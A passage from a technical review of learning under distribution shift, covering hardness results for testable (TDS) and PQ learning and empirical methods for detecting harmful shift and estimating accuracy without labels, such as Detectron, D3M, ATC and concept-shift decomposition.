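If m* is a million, the two bounds leave a range from about a thousand to a million samples, ignoring other factors. For the testing problem, Rademacher complexity alone can't close this gap, because each bound is nearly exact for some classes. Unions of k intervals on a line are close to the lower bound, since testing takes on the order of √k samples while learning takes on the order of k. Stavropoulos's construction uses the test inputs only for testing, so for constant ε it needs roughly k labelled training examples for this class but only about √k test inputs. Bun and colleagues leave an exact characterisation open.

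Ordinary agnostic learning under a known marginal can need much less data than these bounds give. Its sample size depends on *metric entropy*, the logarithm of the number of classifiers needed to approximate every member of the class. Stavropoulos notes that metric entropy is always smaller than the corresponding Rademacher bounds, and much smaller for some classes.

### Why computing the discrepancy is hard

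All known algorithms for computing the discrepancy of halfspaces take exponential time, and a short argument shows why a fast one is unlikely.

For halfspaces, the discrepancy localized at the classifier that always outputs +1 is the largest difference, over all halfspaces, between how often a halfspace outputs +1 under the training and test marginals. As explained earlier, it equals 1 − 2e, where e is the smallest error of any halfspace in separating the test inputs, labelled +1, from the training inputs, labelled −1, in an equal mixture.

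Any labelled dataset with as many +1 as −1 labels can replace the mixture. A fast algorithm for computing the discrepancy would therefore find the smallest error that any halfspace achieves on such a dataset. Finding this error is the central task of agnostic learning without assumptions on the inputs, and it is intractable for halfspaces under standard hardness assumptions.

This doesn't rule out fast TDS learners, because they may reject a shifted test set without measuring the discrepancy. Lower bounds on their running time need a different argument.

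### Statistical query lower bounds

Most of these lower bounds apply to *statistical query* algorithms, which have no access to individual examples. Such an algorithm chooses a function with values between −1 and 1 and receives its average over the training distribution or the test inputs, accurate to within some tolerance. For example, estimating the average of x₁y over the training data with a tolerance of 0.01 would take on the order of 10,000 examples. An algorithm's efficiency depends on how many queries it makes and how small their tolerance is. The model covers gradient descent and moment methods, but not algorithms that solve exact equations in the labels, so a statistical query bound is strong evidence of hardness but doesn't rule out every algorithm.

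For halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, any statistical query algorithm needs time d^Ω(1/ε²) to reach an agnostic error of opt + ε, where Ω(x) means at least a constant times x. As explained earlier, a TDS learner with accuracy ε under the 2026 definition yields an agnostic learner with error opt + O(√ε). Replacing ε with √ε in the first bound turns 1/ε² into 1/ε, so TDS learning takes time at least d^Ω(1/ε).

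The best known algorithm takes time about d^O(1/ε²). For ε = 0.01, the exponent is of order 100 in the lower bound and 10,000 in the upper bound. A conversion that lost only a constant factor in ε, instead of a square root, would raise the lower bound to match the upper bound.

Stavropoulos derives similar bounds for richer classes. For polynomial thresholds of degree q that depend on k directions, the exponent is at least of order q²/ε, compared with about q⁶k⁵/ε⁴ for the known algorithm. For intersections of k halfspaces, the lower bound on the exponent is roughly log k + 1/ε, and the known algorithm has an exponent of k⁶/ε². These bounds hold when ε is not too small compared with 1/d.

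Much less is known under the older definition, which promises an error of λ + opt + ε. For halfspaces, the only known lower bound comes from the noise-free problem. Its exponent is about log(1/ε), and it holds only when d is at most a fixed power of 1/ε. In that range, the noise-free halfspace learner described earlier, which runs in time d^O(log 1/ε), is close to the best possible statistical query algorithm.

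### From rejecting a test set to refusing single inputs

Even noise-free halfspaces appear intractable to learn if the learner can assume nothing about the training distribution. The evidence is a May 2026 proof by Klivans and colleagues that, without such assumptions, TDS learning is computationally equivalent to PQ learning, in which the learner can abstain on individual inputs.

The same step that turned Iterative Chow Filtering into a TDS learner can turn any PQ learner into one. The reverse conversion, from a TDS learner to a PQ learner, is surprising because a TDS learner that rejects doesn't identify which inputs are the problem. Klivans and colleagues infer those inputs from the decision to reject.

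Suppose the TDS learner uses m test inputs. If these are replaced with training inputs, it accepts with probability at least 0.99. Suppose it accepts with probability at most 0.98 on the real test inputs. Then switching from training inputs to test inputs one at a time lowers the acceptance probability by at least 0.01 in total, so at least one of the m switches lowers it by 0.01/m or more. With the other m − 1 inputs fixed at suitable values, the learner becomes a *weak distinguisher*, a program that predicts slightly better than chance whether a single input came from the training or test distribution. For m = 1,000, its advantage over chance is of order 10⁻⁵.

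*Boosting* combines many weak guesses into a reliable one. Standard boosting methods repeatedly reweight the data and look for a new weak guesser. That fails here because the TDS learner may accept the reweighted data. It then provides no distinguisher, and its classifier is accurate only on the reweighted test distribution. Klivans and colleagues instead divide the inputs into regions and run the TDS learner separately on the training and test data in each region:

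- If it almost always accepts, the PQ learner trusts the region and uses the resulting classifier there. It takes a majority vote over several runs to make failure unlikely.
- If almost no training inputs reach the region, the PQ learner abstains there, which adds little to its rejection rate.
- If almost no test inputs reach the region, the PQ learner gives an arbitrary answer, which adds little to its test error.
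- Otherwise, the TDS learner rejects often enough to yield a weak distinguisher, which sends each input to one of two regions at the next level.

An input's path resembles a random walk in which training inputs drift slightly to the right and test inputs slightly to the left. After T steps, the drift is of order T/m and the random variation is of order √T, so the drift is much larger than the variation once T is well above m². At the last level, the PQ learner abstains on the left half and answers on the right half. Neighbouring paths merge, so the number of regions grows only as T². The final rejection rate and test error are both O(ε).

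The total running time is polynomial in that of the TDS learner, but the construction is impractical. With m = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, m²·log(1/ε) is about 4.6 million levels, which gives more than 10 trillion possible regions. The construction is useful because it transfers hardness results from PQ learning to TDS learning.

The proof requires a TDS learner that works for every training distribution, because the training inputs in a single region may be distributed very differently from the original distribution. For example, a Gaussian restricted to one region is no longer Gaussian. An assumption about every individual input, such as boundedness, still holds in each region.

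### Halfspaces and the problem of learning DNF formulas

A *conjunction* is a classifier that outputs +1 exactly when certain features all have required values. Every conjunction is also a halfspace. For example, "x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all +1" is the same condition as "x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is at least 3". Earlier work proved that PQ learning of conjunctions is at least as hard as ordinary learning of DNF formulas, which join conjunctions with OR. By the equivalence of PQ and TDS learning, TDS learning of halfspaces with no assumption on the training inputs is also at least as hard as ordinary learning of DNF formulas.

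*Reliable* learning connects the problem of learning DNF formulas to PQ and TDS learning. A reliable classifier must almost never answer +1 wrongly but may miss some positives. In a DNF formula with s conjunctions, no conjunction is +1 where the formula is −1, and at least one covers at least 1/s of the positive inputs. A reliable learner for conjunctions therefore finds a classifier that does almost as well as that conjunction, and boosting can combine many such classifiers into an accurate approximation of the formula. Reliable agnostic learning is computationally equivalent to PQ learning, and therefore also to TDS learning with no assumptions about the training distribution.

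Klivans and colleagues describe DNF learning as a long-standing open problem that researchers believe has no polynomial-time algorithm. A fast algorithm for DNF formulas would remove this barrier, so it is not a proof of impossibility. Their second barrier is that TDS learning of halfspaces to accuracy ε is at least as hard as ordinary learning of an intersection of about 1/ε halfspaces, and it was unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists even for an intersection of two. Under suitable cryptographic assumptions, intersections of polynomially many halfspaces take more than polynomial time to learn.

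Requiring a *margin*, a gap between the inputs and the boundary, doesn't avoid the first barrier. With yes-or-no features, no input comes very close to the boundary of a conjunction, so the hard cases already have a margin. Noise-free halfspaces are easy to learn without shift, whatever the distribution of the inputs, so the difficulty comes from having to certify predictions on a new distribution.

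### Letting the learner ask for labels

The barrier does not apply if, before seeing the test data, the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses. Klivans and colleagues give a polynomial-time PQ learner for noise-free halfspaces in this setting, with no assumption about either distribution.

For a homogeneous halfspace with normal vector w, the learner generates Gaussian inputs itself, queries their labels, and averages the products of label and input to estimate w. Suppose all inputs have length one and the estimate is within γ/3 of w. The learner outputs a label only when the estimated value of w · x is at least 2γ/3 in absolute value. The true value then has the same sign, so every label it outputs is correct. The learner also never abstains on an input with |w · x| ≥ γ.

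The training inputs may all lie very close to the boundary, so the learner changes coordinates with a *Forster transform*, which spreads the inputs out enough to give a reasonable share of them a margin. It learns to label those, removes them, and repeats this on the rest. In d dimensions, each round removes at least 1/(4d) of the remaining training inputs. With 13 measurements, an extra coordinate for the offset (so d = 14) and ε = 0.1, at most 168 rounds are enough to reduce the training sample to 5% or less of its original size.

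With high probability, every answer the learner gives is correct, so it doesn't need test inputs. But it must be able to query the label of any point, including points with impossible measurements, such as a negative cholesterol level. A doctor couldn't provide a diagnosis to use as the label for such a point. The result also assumes that a single halfspace labels every point correctly, so it doesn't apply when the labelling rule changes between training and test.

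### Clean labels with shift and noisy labels without it

TDS learning with λ = 0 has to deal with shift but not with noise, while ordinary agnostic learning has to deal with noise but not with shift. For a fixed training marginal, neither problem is harder in every case:

| Class and training inputs | TDS learning with λ = 0 | Agnostic learning without shift |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces, Gaussian | Time d^O(log 1/ε) | Time d^Ω(1/ε²) for statistical query algorithms |
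| Parity functions, uniform | Polynomial time | Believed to take nearly exponential time |
| Monotone functions, uniform | At least 2^(0.04d) training or test examples | Time about 2^√d for constant ε |
| Convex sets, Gaussian | At least 2^(0.04d) training or test examples | Time about 2^√d for constant ε |

Label noise can be a greater difficulty than distribution shift when learning parity functions. Each correct label gives an exact equation for which coordinates matter, and enough equations determine the label of every input, including inputs that only the test distribution produces. A few wrong labels make the equations inconsistent. For monotone functions, shift is the greater difficulty, because correct labels in one part of the hypercube may give no information about the labels in another part.

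When nothing is assumed about the training distribution, TDS learning with λ = 0 is no harder than agnostic learning, because reliable learning is no harder. Monotone functions are consistent with this, since the running time of about 2^√d applies only to uniform inputs. An arbitrary distribution may put all its weight on inputs with exactly half of their features equal to +1, and there are about 10²⁹ of these for d = 100. No two of them are comparable, so a monotone function can label them in any way, and even ordinary learning needs an enormous sample.

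## Experiments on detecting harmful shift without labels

The proofs describe the worst case, so they leave open how well methods that need less computation work on real data. Researchers test such methods on datasets with labelled examples from two places. They give the method the labelled examples from the first place and only the inputs from the second. The method either decides whether to raise an alarm or estimates the classifier's accuracy, and the researchers check its answer against the withheld labels.

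For alarms, they report the *detection rate*, which is the share of shifted test samples that trigger an alarm, and the *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of samples from the training distribution that trigger one. For accuracy estimates, they report the average gap between the estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

Three benchmarks recur in these experiments. The first uses heart disease records from Cleveland and Hungary for training and from Switzerland and Long Beach for testing. The second uses CIFAR-10 for training and CIFAR-10.1 for testing. In the third, Camelyon17, the classifier must recognise cancer in small images of lymph node tissue, and the test images come from a hospital that stains and scans its slides differently. Classifiers lose accuracy on all three benchmarks, so they are good for counting missed alarms. But a program that raised an alarm at any difference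 in the inputs would score 100%, so the benchmarks can't show whether a method detects harm or only change.

### Training a second classifier to disagree

Rejectron abstains on individual inputs where classifiers that fit the training data disagree. Ginsberg and colleagues used the same idea to build Detectron, which raises an alarm about a whole test sample when such disagreements are unusually common in it. They first had to solve several practical problems with Rejectron, which handles only two labels and has no protection against overfitting. It also repeats each training example as many times as there are training examples, so 50,000 photographs would become 2.5 billion.

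Detectron works as follows with n test inputs:

1. It trains a second classifier of the same type on the labelled training data, with a small reward for disagreeing with the original classifier on the test inputs. Each disagreement counts 1/(n + 1) as much as one correct training label, so all n together count for less than a single training label.
2. It removes the test inputs on which the two classifiers disagree and trains another classifier to disagree on the rest. It trains at most five in this way.
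3. It computes the share of the n test inputs on which at least one of these classifiers disagreed with the original.
4. It repeats the procedure 100 times on held-out inputs from the training distribution, n at a time. If the share for the test inputs is higher than in 95% of these runs, it raises an alarm.

The comparison in step 4 is necessary because a flexible classifier can eventually learn to disagree on almost anything. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained such classifiers for too long on photographs, the disagreement rate approached 100% with and without a shift. Detectron therefore stops training early if accuracy on held-out training data falls by more than 5%.

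In the earlier threshold example, the training data leaves a gap between 0.49 and 0.51. Thresholds that fit the data can disagree on about 2% of unshifted inputs, on none of the inputs between 0.8 and 1, and on half of those between 0.48 and 0.52. An ideal Detectron would raise an alarm only for the shift to inputs between 0.48 and 0.52. It would accept the harmless shift to inputs between 0.8 and 1, which moment matching and Chow matching reject.

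A second version of Detectron averages all its classifiers' probabilities for each label and tests whether these averages are more uncertain on the test inputs than on held-out training inputs. The table gives the detection rates with 10, 20 and 50 test inputs, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Each detection rate comes from 100 random test samples.

| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
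|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 24%, 57%, 82% | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% |
| Detectron, uncertainty | 45%, 88%, 100% | 35%, 56%, 92% | 97%, 100%, 100% |
| Independently trained networks, uncertainty | 13%, 32%, 64% | 33%, 52%, 68% | 14%, 26%, 82% |
| Classifier that separates training from test inputs | 15%, 51%, 98% | 3%, 4%, 4% | 11%, 59%, 59% |

Detectron's advantage is largest on the tissue images when there are only 10 inputs. On the heart records, the separating classifier matches Detectron at about 40 patients. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) uses Detectron in its experiments because the method needs little tuning and works best with fewer than 100 test inputs.

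The disagreements also seem to be related to mistakes. As Detectron removed more of the CIFAR inputs on which its classifiers disagreed, accuracy on the remaining inputs rose, so the early disagreements were often on photographs that the original classifier got wrong.

Detectron assumes that some classifier of the chosen type is nearly right on both distributions, which is close to assuming a small λ. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss harmful shifts if the type is too simple. This would happen in the earlier task, where thresholds can't express the fixed labelling rule. All the thresholds that fit the training data give the test inputs the same labels, so Detectron would not flag the shift, although every one of those labels is wrong. It would also miss a change in the labelling rule alone.

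Detectron is the closest of the methods in these experiments to PQ and TDS learning, but it is not a TDS learner, because it doesn't guarantee any error bound when it raises no alarm. None of the experiments described here applies moment matching or Chow matching to real data, so they give no estimate of how often a TDS learner would reject a real hospital's records.

### An error bound from disagreement

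Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) used a similar search to bound the test error itself. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes the bound as the sum of the training error of a classifier h, a sampling term and the localized discrepancy. It resembles the classical bound but has no λ. Rosenfeld and Garg estimated the localized discrepancy by training *critics*, classifiers meant to disagree with h much more often on test inputs than on training inputs.

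The bound omits λ by making an extra assumption. Let g be the true labelling rule, the same in training and testing. The error of h rises from training to testing by exactly dis_test(h, g) − dis_train(h, g), so the bound is valid if replacing g with some critic makes this difference at least as large. Checking this assumption requires test labels. The assumption fails in the task that thresholds can't express, where h, the threshold at 0.5, has no training error and a test error of 1. The best critic among the thresholds is the one at 1, which disagrees with h on every test input and on a third of the training inputs. The bound is then 2/3, which is too low by 1/3, the value of λ in that task.

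### A flaw in the usual training losses

Finding a critic is also technically difficult, because neural networks learn by small adjustments that reduce a smooth loss, while a count of disagreements changes in jumps. Rosenfeld and Garg's method and Detectron therefore use smooth substitutes for the count. In December 2025, Marchant and colleagues proved that both substitutes are *inconsistent* when there are more than two labels. Even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible critic, minimising the substitute can fail to maximise the real difference in disagreement.

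An example with five labels shows why. Suppose an input is three times as common in testing as in training, and disagreement and agreement have equal weight. The critic should disagree with h on this input, because it gains three times as much as it loses. But Detectron's loss rewards the critic for spreading its probability evenly over the labels h did not choose, and is smallest when h's label has probability 0.25 and each of the other four has 0.1875. Since h's label is still the most probable, the critic agrees with h.

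With five labels and equal weights, this critic starts to disagree only when an input is four times as common in the test data as in the training data. The threshold is 1.6 with Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, and the correct threshold is 1. The problem disappears with only two labels, because the single alternative label gets all the remaining probability.

Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic gives to the label of h. They state that this loss is consistent for any number of labels. In the example, p is again 0.25, but the critic can now disagree with h by putting the other 0.75 on a single label. But splitting the 0.75 evenly gives the same loss, and the critic then agrees with h as before. The consistency theorem therefore seems to need a further condition on how the critic distributes the remaining probability.

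The new loss detected shift better in an experiment on heart disease data. The original Detectron experiment on this data had used only two labels, sick and healthy, for which the old and new losses are equivalent. Marchant and colleagues restored the five levels of severity and repeated the test 500 times for each sample size. They measured the probability that a shifted sample gets a higher disagreement score than an unshifted one. The new loss raised this probability from 0.821 to 0.908 with 10 patients, from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20, and from 0.995 to 1.000 with 50.

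They also recomputed the error bounds for 130 combinations of shifts and models from 11 image benchmarks. Searching with the new loss gave the largest difference in disagreement in almost 80% of them. A search that misses the maximum makes the bound too low, so a larger value makes the bound more trustworthy. But when the allowed probability of failure was very small, the bounds from both losses failed more often than allowed.

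### Monitoring without retraining

Detectron trains new classifiers for every check and needs access to the training data, which privacy rules may forbid after deployment. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a monitor, D3M, that avoids both requirements. It needs a network whose last layer outputs a probability distribution over the labels' scores instead of a single set of scores.

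For each of 1,000 batches of held-out inputs from the training distribution, D3M draws 5,000 random sets of labels from the network's own distribution and records the largest share of the batch on which any set disagrees with the network's usual predictions. During deployment, it computes the same number for a batch of test inputs and raises an alarm if the result is above the 90th percentile of the recorded values. Because D3M draws each input's label separately, the number mainly reflects the network's uncertainty about the batch.

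At a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, D3M had these detection rates:

| Test inputs | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

These figures probably overstate what a hospital would see. The researchers chose D3M's settings partly by how well they detected the shifts in the benchmarks, but a hospital has no labelled examples of future shifts to tune on. They also counted only training runs whose false-alarm rate on unshifted data was below 10%. Even among these runs, the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for 50 heart patients. The published comparison also favours D3M because it leaves out Detectron's stronger version and gives the older methods the same rates as in the Detectron paper, where the false-alarm rate was 5%. At 20 and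 50 inputs, Detectron's stronger version beats D3M on all three benchmarks while allowing half as many false alarms.

The researchers also tested D3M on a shift that did little harm. They used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, with about 900 features each, to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost almost no accuracy over the following years, and D3M raised few false alarms. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures that included patients over 85, whose death rate was 7.8%, compared with 0.8% for the younger group. Performance fell clearly as the share of older patients grew, and all the monitors in the comparison detected the change. The first test is more informative, because a monitor that flags any change, harmful or not, would also have passed the second.

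The supporting theory assumes that the labelling rule stays the same and belongs to the class, and it applies to an idealised D3M that searches all classifiers with low training error. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues prove that this monitor has almost no power if the largest disagreement between these classifiers and the original is no higher in testing than in training, even if the shift is harmful. Suppose the original classifier has a training error of 10%, and others with the same error disagree with it on up to 20% of training inputs. A shift that raises the original classifier's true error to 18% can then go undetected, because the largest disagreement may still be no more than 20%. A more accurate original classifier reduces this problem.

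A richer class causes false alarms instead of missed ones. A very flexible classifier can disagree with the original only where inputs are more common in the test data than in the training data. The largest increase in disagreement then approaches the total variation distance between the training and test input distributions, so the monitor flags almost any change as harmful. The training data can't show which class suits a future shift.

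### Estimating accuracy from confidence

An alarm doesn't show how much accuracy the classifier has lost. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) estimate accuracy from the classifier's confidence, such as the probability it gives to its chosen label. Their method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), uses held-out labelled training data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of inputs below it equals the classifier's error. The share of test inputs below this threshold is the estimated test error. For example, suppose a classifier is wrong on 20% of the held-out inputs, and 20% of all held-out inputs have a confidence below 0.7. The threshold is then 0.7, and if 35% of test inputs fall below it, ATC estimates a test accuracy of 65%.

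When the distribution changes, ATC only requires the share of inputs below the threshold to stay equal to the share the classifier gets wrong. The two sets of inputs can differ. The researchers compared ATC with two simpler estimates. One is the classifier's average confidence, after a correction that makes confidence match accuracy on training data. The other is the rate at which two separately trained networks agree. The table gives the average errors in percentage points.

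| Shift | Average confidence | Agreement of two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a new collection of photographs | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet to new collections of photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living-17, same subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

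ATC was the most accurate in every row, but its errors were large when the test data contained new subgroups. In these tests, the categories stayed the same while the kinds of objects within them changed, as when a dog classifier is tested on breeds that were absent from its training data. An error of 18 points is too large for most decisions about whether to keep using a classifier. Medical data can also contain new subgroups, such as patients with a form of a disease that was absent from the training data.

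ATC fails completely when the classifier is confident and wrong. In the task that thresholds can't express, the threshold at 0.5 makes no training errors, so ATC puts its confidence threshold below every training score. If confidence grows with the distance from 0.5, all test inputs are above the confidence threshold, and ATC estimates an accuracy of 100% when the true accuracy is zero.

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can avoid such failures in general. By the two-worlds argument, an arbitrary classifier's test accuracy can be determined from the training distribution and the test marginal only if these, together with the assumed kind of shift, uniquely determine the test labelling rule. Estimating its accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

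Their result also applies to a choice between two ordinary assumptions, covariate shift and *label shift*. Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. Consider a diagnostic test that is positive for 90% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, and a classifier that repeats its result. In training, half of the patients are sick, so 55% of tests are positive and the classifier's error is 15%. In new data, 34% of tests are positive. Under covariate shift, each test result is as reliable as before, and the error falls to 13.5%. Under label shift, 20% of patients are sick, and the error rises to 18%. The unlabelled data is the same in both cases, so no estimate of the error can be right under both assumptions.

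Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022), propose a weaker assumption that can cover both kinds of change, called *sparse joint shift*. The joint distribution of the label and a few features may change, but the distribution of the other features given those stays the same. In their example, a company's customers start to cancel more often in some states and less often in others, while the distribution of other features stays the same among customers with the same state and outcome.

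The method of Chen and colleagues reweights the training examples so that their inputs match the test inputs, using weights that depend only on the label and a few features. It then estimates the classifier's test accuracy from its accuracy on the weighted examples. On real datasets with natural shifts, this reduced the estimation error by up to 66% compared with standard methods. The unchanged features must differ enough between labels to reveal the new label frequencies. If more than half of the features may change, this condition can fail, and several test distributions then fit the same unlabelled data.

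### Using a few true labels

A small supply of true labels removes the need for such assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many synthetic labels produced by another model. In its experiments, the monitor receives one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs at each time step.

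The true labels correct the bias of the synthetic ones. Suppose the classifier's error on the unlabelled inputs is 12% according to the synthetic labels. On the labelled inputs, its error is 15% according to the synthetic labels and 20% according to the true ones. The synthetic labels therefore underestimate the error on the labelled inputs by 5 percentage points, and adding this to the 12% gives a corrected estimate of 17%. This estimate is right on average however bad the synthetic labels are, but it is less precise when they are bad. The monitor raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original error plus a tolerance.

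The probability that the new monitor ever raises a false alarm is at most a chosen level, whatever kind of shift occurs. The main experiments used a level of 25%, much higher than Detectron's 5%, but it covers the whole monitoring period instead of a single test. When the researchers gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, the true average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The new monitor raised its alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only true labels did so at about step 800. A monitor without any true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. The new monitor had received 760 true labels by the time of its alarm, so the synthetic labels reduced the number of true labels needed by only about 40.

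The researchers also monitored a small language model answering exam-style questions, which they made harder from step 200. The true average error passed the limit at step 280. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only true labels raised one at about step 530. Better synthetic labels reduced the average time to alarm from 509 steps with a small labelling model to 450 with GPT-4.1.

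The monitor works even if λ is large, but it needs true labels for a random sample of current inputs. If a hospital learns the diagnosis only for patients who come back, the correction may be wrong for everyone else. The monitor can also be slow because it tracks the average error since deployment. If the error is 10% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 40%, the true average takes another 200 steps to reach 15%, and allowing for sampling error adds to the delay.

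### Replaying the change on labelled data

When labels arrive weeks late, a company may have detailed records of what changed in its data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to reproduce the change on older data whose labels are known. It distinguishes a change in the population from a fault in the software that prepares the inputs. For example, a music service may record less listening because its customers have lost interest or because a program has failed to match customers to their listening history. The inputs may look the same in both cases, but only customers who have lost interest are more likely to cancel.

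Existing methods usually assume one of the two causes. Reweighting assumes that the population has changed. *Optimal transport* pairs new records with old ones and carries over the old labels, which is suitable if only the way data are recorded has changed. Leest and colleagues used both methods to estimate the F1 score of a model that predicts customer cancellations. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and falsely predicted cancellations. When customers really became less active, reweighting misestimated the score by 0.01 and optimal transport by 0.41. When the software failed to match customers to their history, reweighting was off by 0.16 and optimal transport by 0.05.

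Counterfactual model testing reproduces both kinds of change in the old, labeled records. For example, if age is missing from 60% of new records, the method deletes it from 60% of the old ones and fills the gaps as the real system would. It then reweights the old records to match the new ones on unaffected features, such as country, and uses the labels to measure the model's accuracy. The table gives the average errors of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, for faults that caused missing values.

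| Prediction task | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport | Replaying both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve tasks from the TableShift benchmark | 3.4 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Cancelled subscriptions | 13.5 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Loan defaults | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The researchers simulated the faults and, in these tests, gave the method a complete list of them. In a further experiment with four faults at once, its estimates became less accurate when the list included fewer of them. The comparison doesn't include ATC or other confidence-based estimates.

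The method can also estimate which repair would help most. The most obvious fault was not always the most harmful. In one week of a 12-week simulation with the cancellation model, for example, missing customer profiles affected many records, but restoring them would have improved the F1 score only slightly.

The method assumes, instead of a small λ, that customers who are alike in the features used for reweighting still have the same distribution of other features and outcomes. This assumption probably failed in the eighth week of the simulation, when the method missed a sharp drop in the model's performance. The drop also occurred in the real data without the simulated faults, and the cancellation rate had almost doubled since the week before. The researchers don't know the cause. Labels arrived after 37 days in this simulation, so the company would have discovered the drop more than a month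 later.

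## How labels differ between real training and test data

With test labels, researchers can work out how much of a classifier's loss of accuracy came from a change in the labelling rule, which they can't do with unlabelled test data. Such a change can also make λ large for every concept class, even a rich one, so the share of real accuracy losses that comes from changed rules is a rough guide to how useful guarantees in terms of λ are.

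### Splitting a loss of accuracy in two

To measure the effect of a changed rule, one has to compare the classifier's errors on the same inputs under both rules. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) does this with a *shared distribution*, which favours inputs that are common in both the training and the test data. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of an input x in training and testing, its shared probability is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). The method moves from training to testing in three steps:

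1. It replaces the training inputs with shared inputs and keeps the training rule.
2. It keeps the shared inputs and switches to the test rule.
3. It replaces the shared inputs with test inputs and keeps the test rule.

The rise in error at step 2 is the part due to the changed rule, and the rest is due to changed inputs.

Suppose 80% of the training patients are young and 20% are old, while the test population has the opposite mix. The classifier is wrong on 10% of young and 20% of old patients under the training rule, and on 15% and 30% under the test rule, so its overall error rises from 12% to 27%. The shared distribution is half young and half old. Moving from the training mix to the shared mix adds 3 percentage points, changing the rule adds 7.5, and moving from the shared mix to the test mix adds 4.5. The changed rule therefore accounts for half of the increase.

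The split depends on the method. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a simpler version that changes all the inputs first, then the rule. In the same example, this version gives 6 points for the inputs and 9 for the rule, so the rule's share rises to 60%.

### Changed rules in tabular data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the shared-distribution method to five datasets from the US census and traffic records. They trained 22 kinds of models in more than 86,000 configurations and studied 169 pairs of training and test populations. For each pair, they split the loss of the best XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees. Among pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, the changed rule caused over half of the loss in 87.2% of cases. (The paper's introduction gives 80%.)

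The table shows one pair from each of the seven settings. R² measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a model's accuracy on the training population predicts its accuracy on the test population.

| Task | Training and test populations | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to changed rule | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Residential mobility | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
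| Taxi trips | New York, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health coverage | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health coverage | 2010, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly younger, mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Among the natural shifts, only the one over time came mainly from a change in the inputs, so the researchers constructed the last pair by sampling different age groups. The R² values show that a changed rule also makes a model's accuracy on the training data a less reliable guide to its accuracy on the test data. In the accident data, a model's accuracy in California gave almost no information about its accuracy in Oregon, so choosing the model with the lowest training error would have helped little.

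Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause most of these changes. For instance, income depends on local economic conditions, which census records don't contain. Two people with identical records may therefore have different chances of earning over $50,000 in California and Puerto Rico. The difference was especially large for college-educated people in business and education jobs. If a missing variable is the cause, recording it could make the rule stable again. The researchers expect fewer such changes in photographs and text, where the input usually contains most of the information needed for the label.

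A test on inputs alone would probably have flagged Puerto Rico, since the two populations differ in many ways. But the changed rule would not have triggered the test, which would also flag harmless differences. Liu and colleagues found harmless differences in five datasets that researchers often use to compare demographic groups. They trained a model on the largest group, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. The model did almost as well as one fitted to the smallest group.

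Those five datasets also show how much the result depends on which populations are compared. Liu and colleagues concentrated on differences between places and times and picked the pairs in the table to represent a wide range of rule changes, so their percentages are not estimates for all deployed classifiers. An expanded version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; revised 2025), covers eight datasets and 172 pairs, and changed rules are still the most common kind of shift. Algorithms designed to be robust to shift did no better than ordinary ones.

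### How reliable the splits are

The shared-distribution method works only if the two populations have inputs in common. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) avoids this restriction by pairing each training input with nearby test inputs and comparing their labels. Chen and Xia applied the method to a public contest on predicting enzyme stability, in which thousands of participants had struggled. They trained a network on 60 enzyme families, tested it on 120 others, and concluded that a large change in the labeling rule between families explained the failure.

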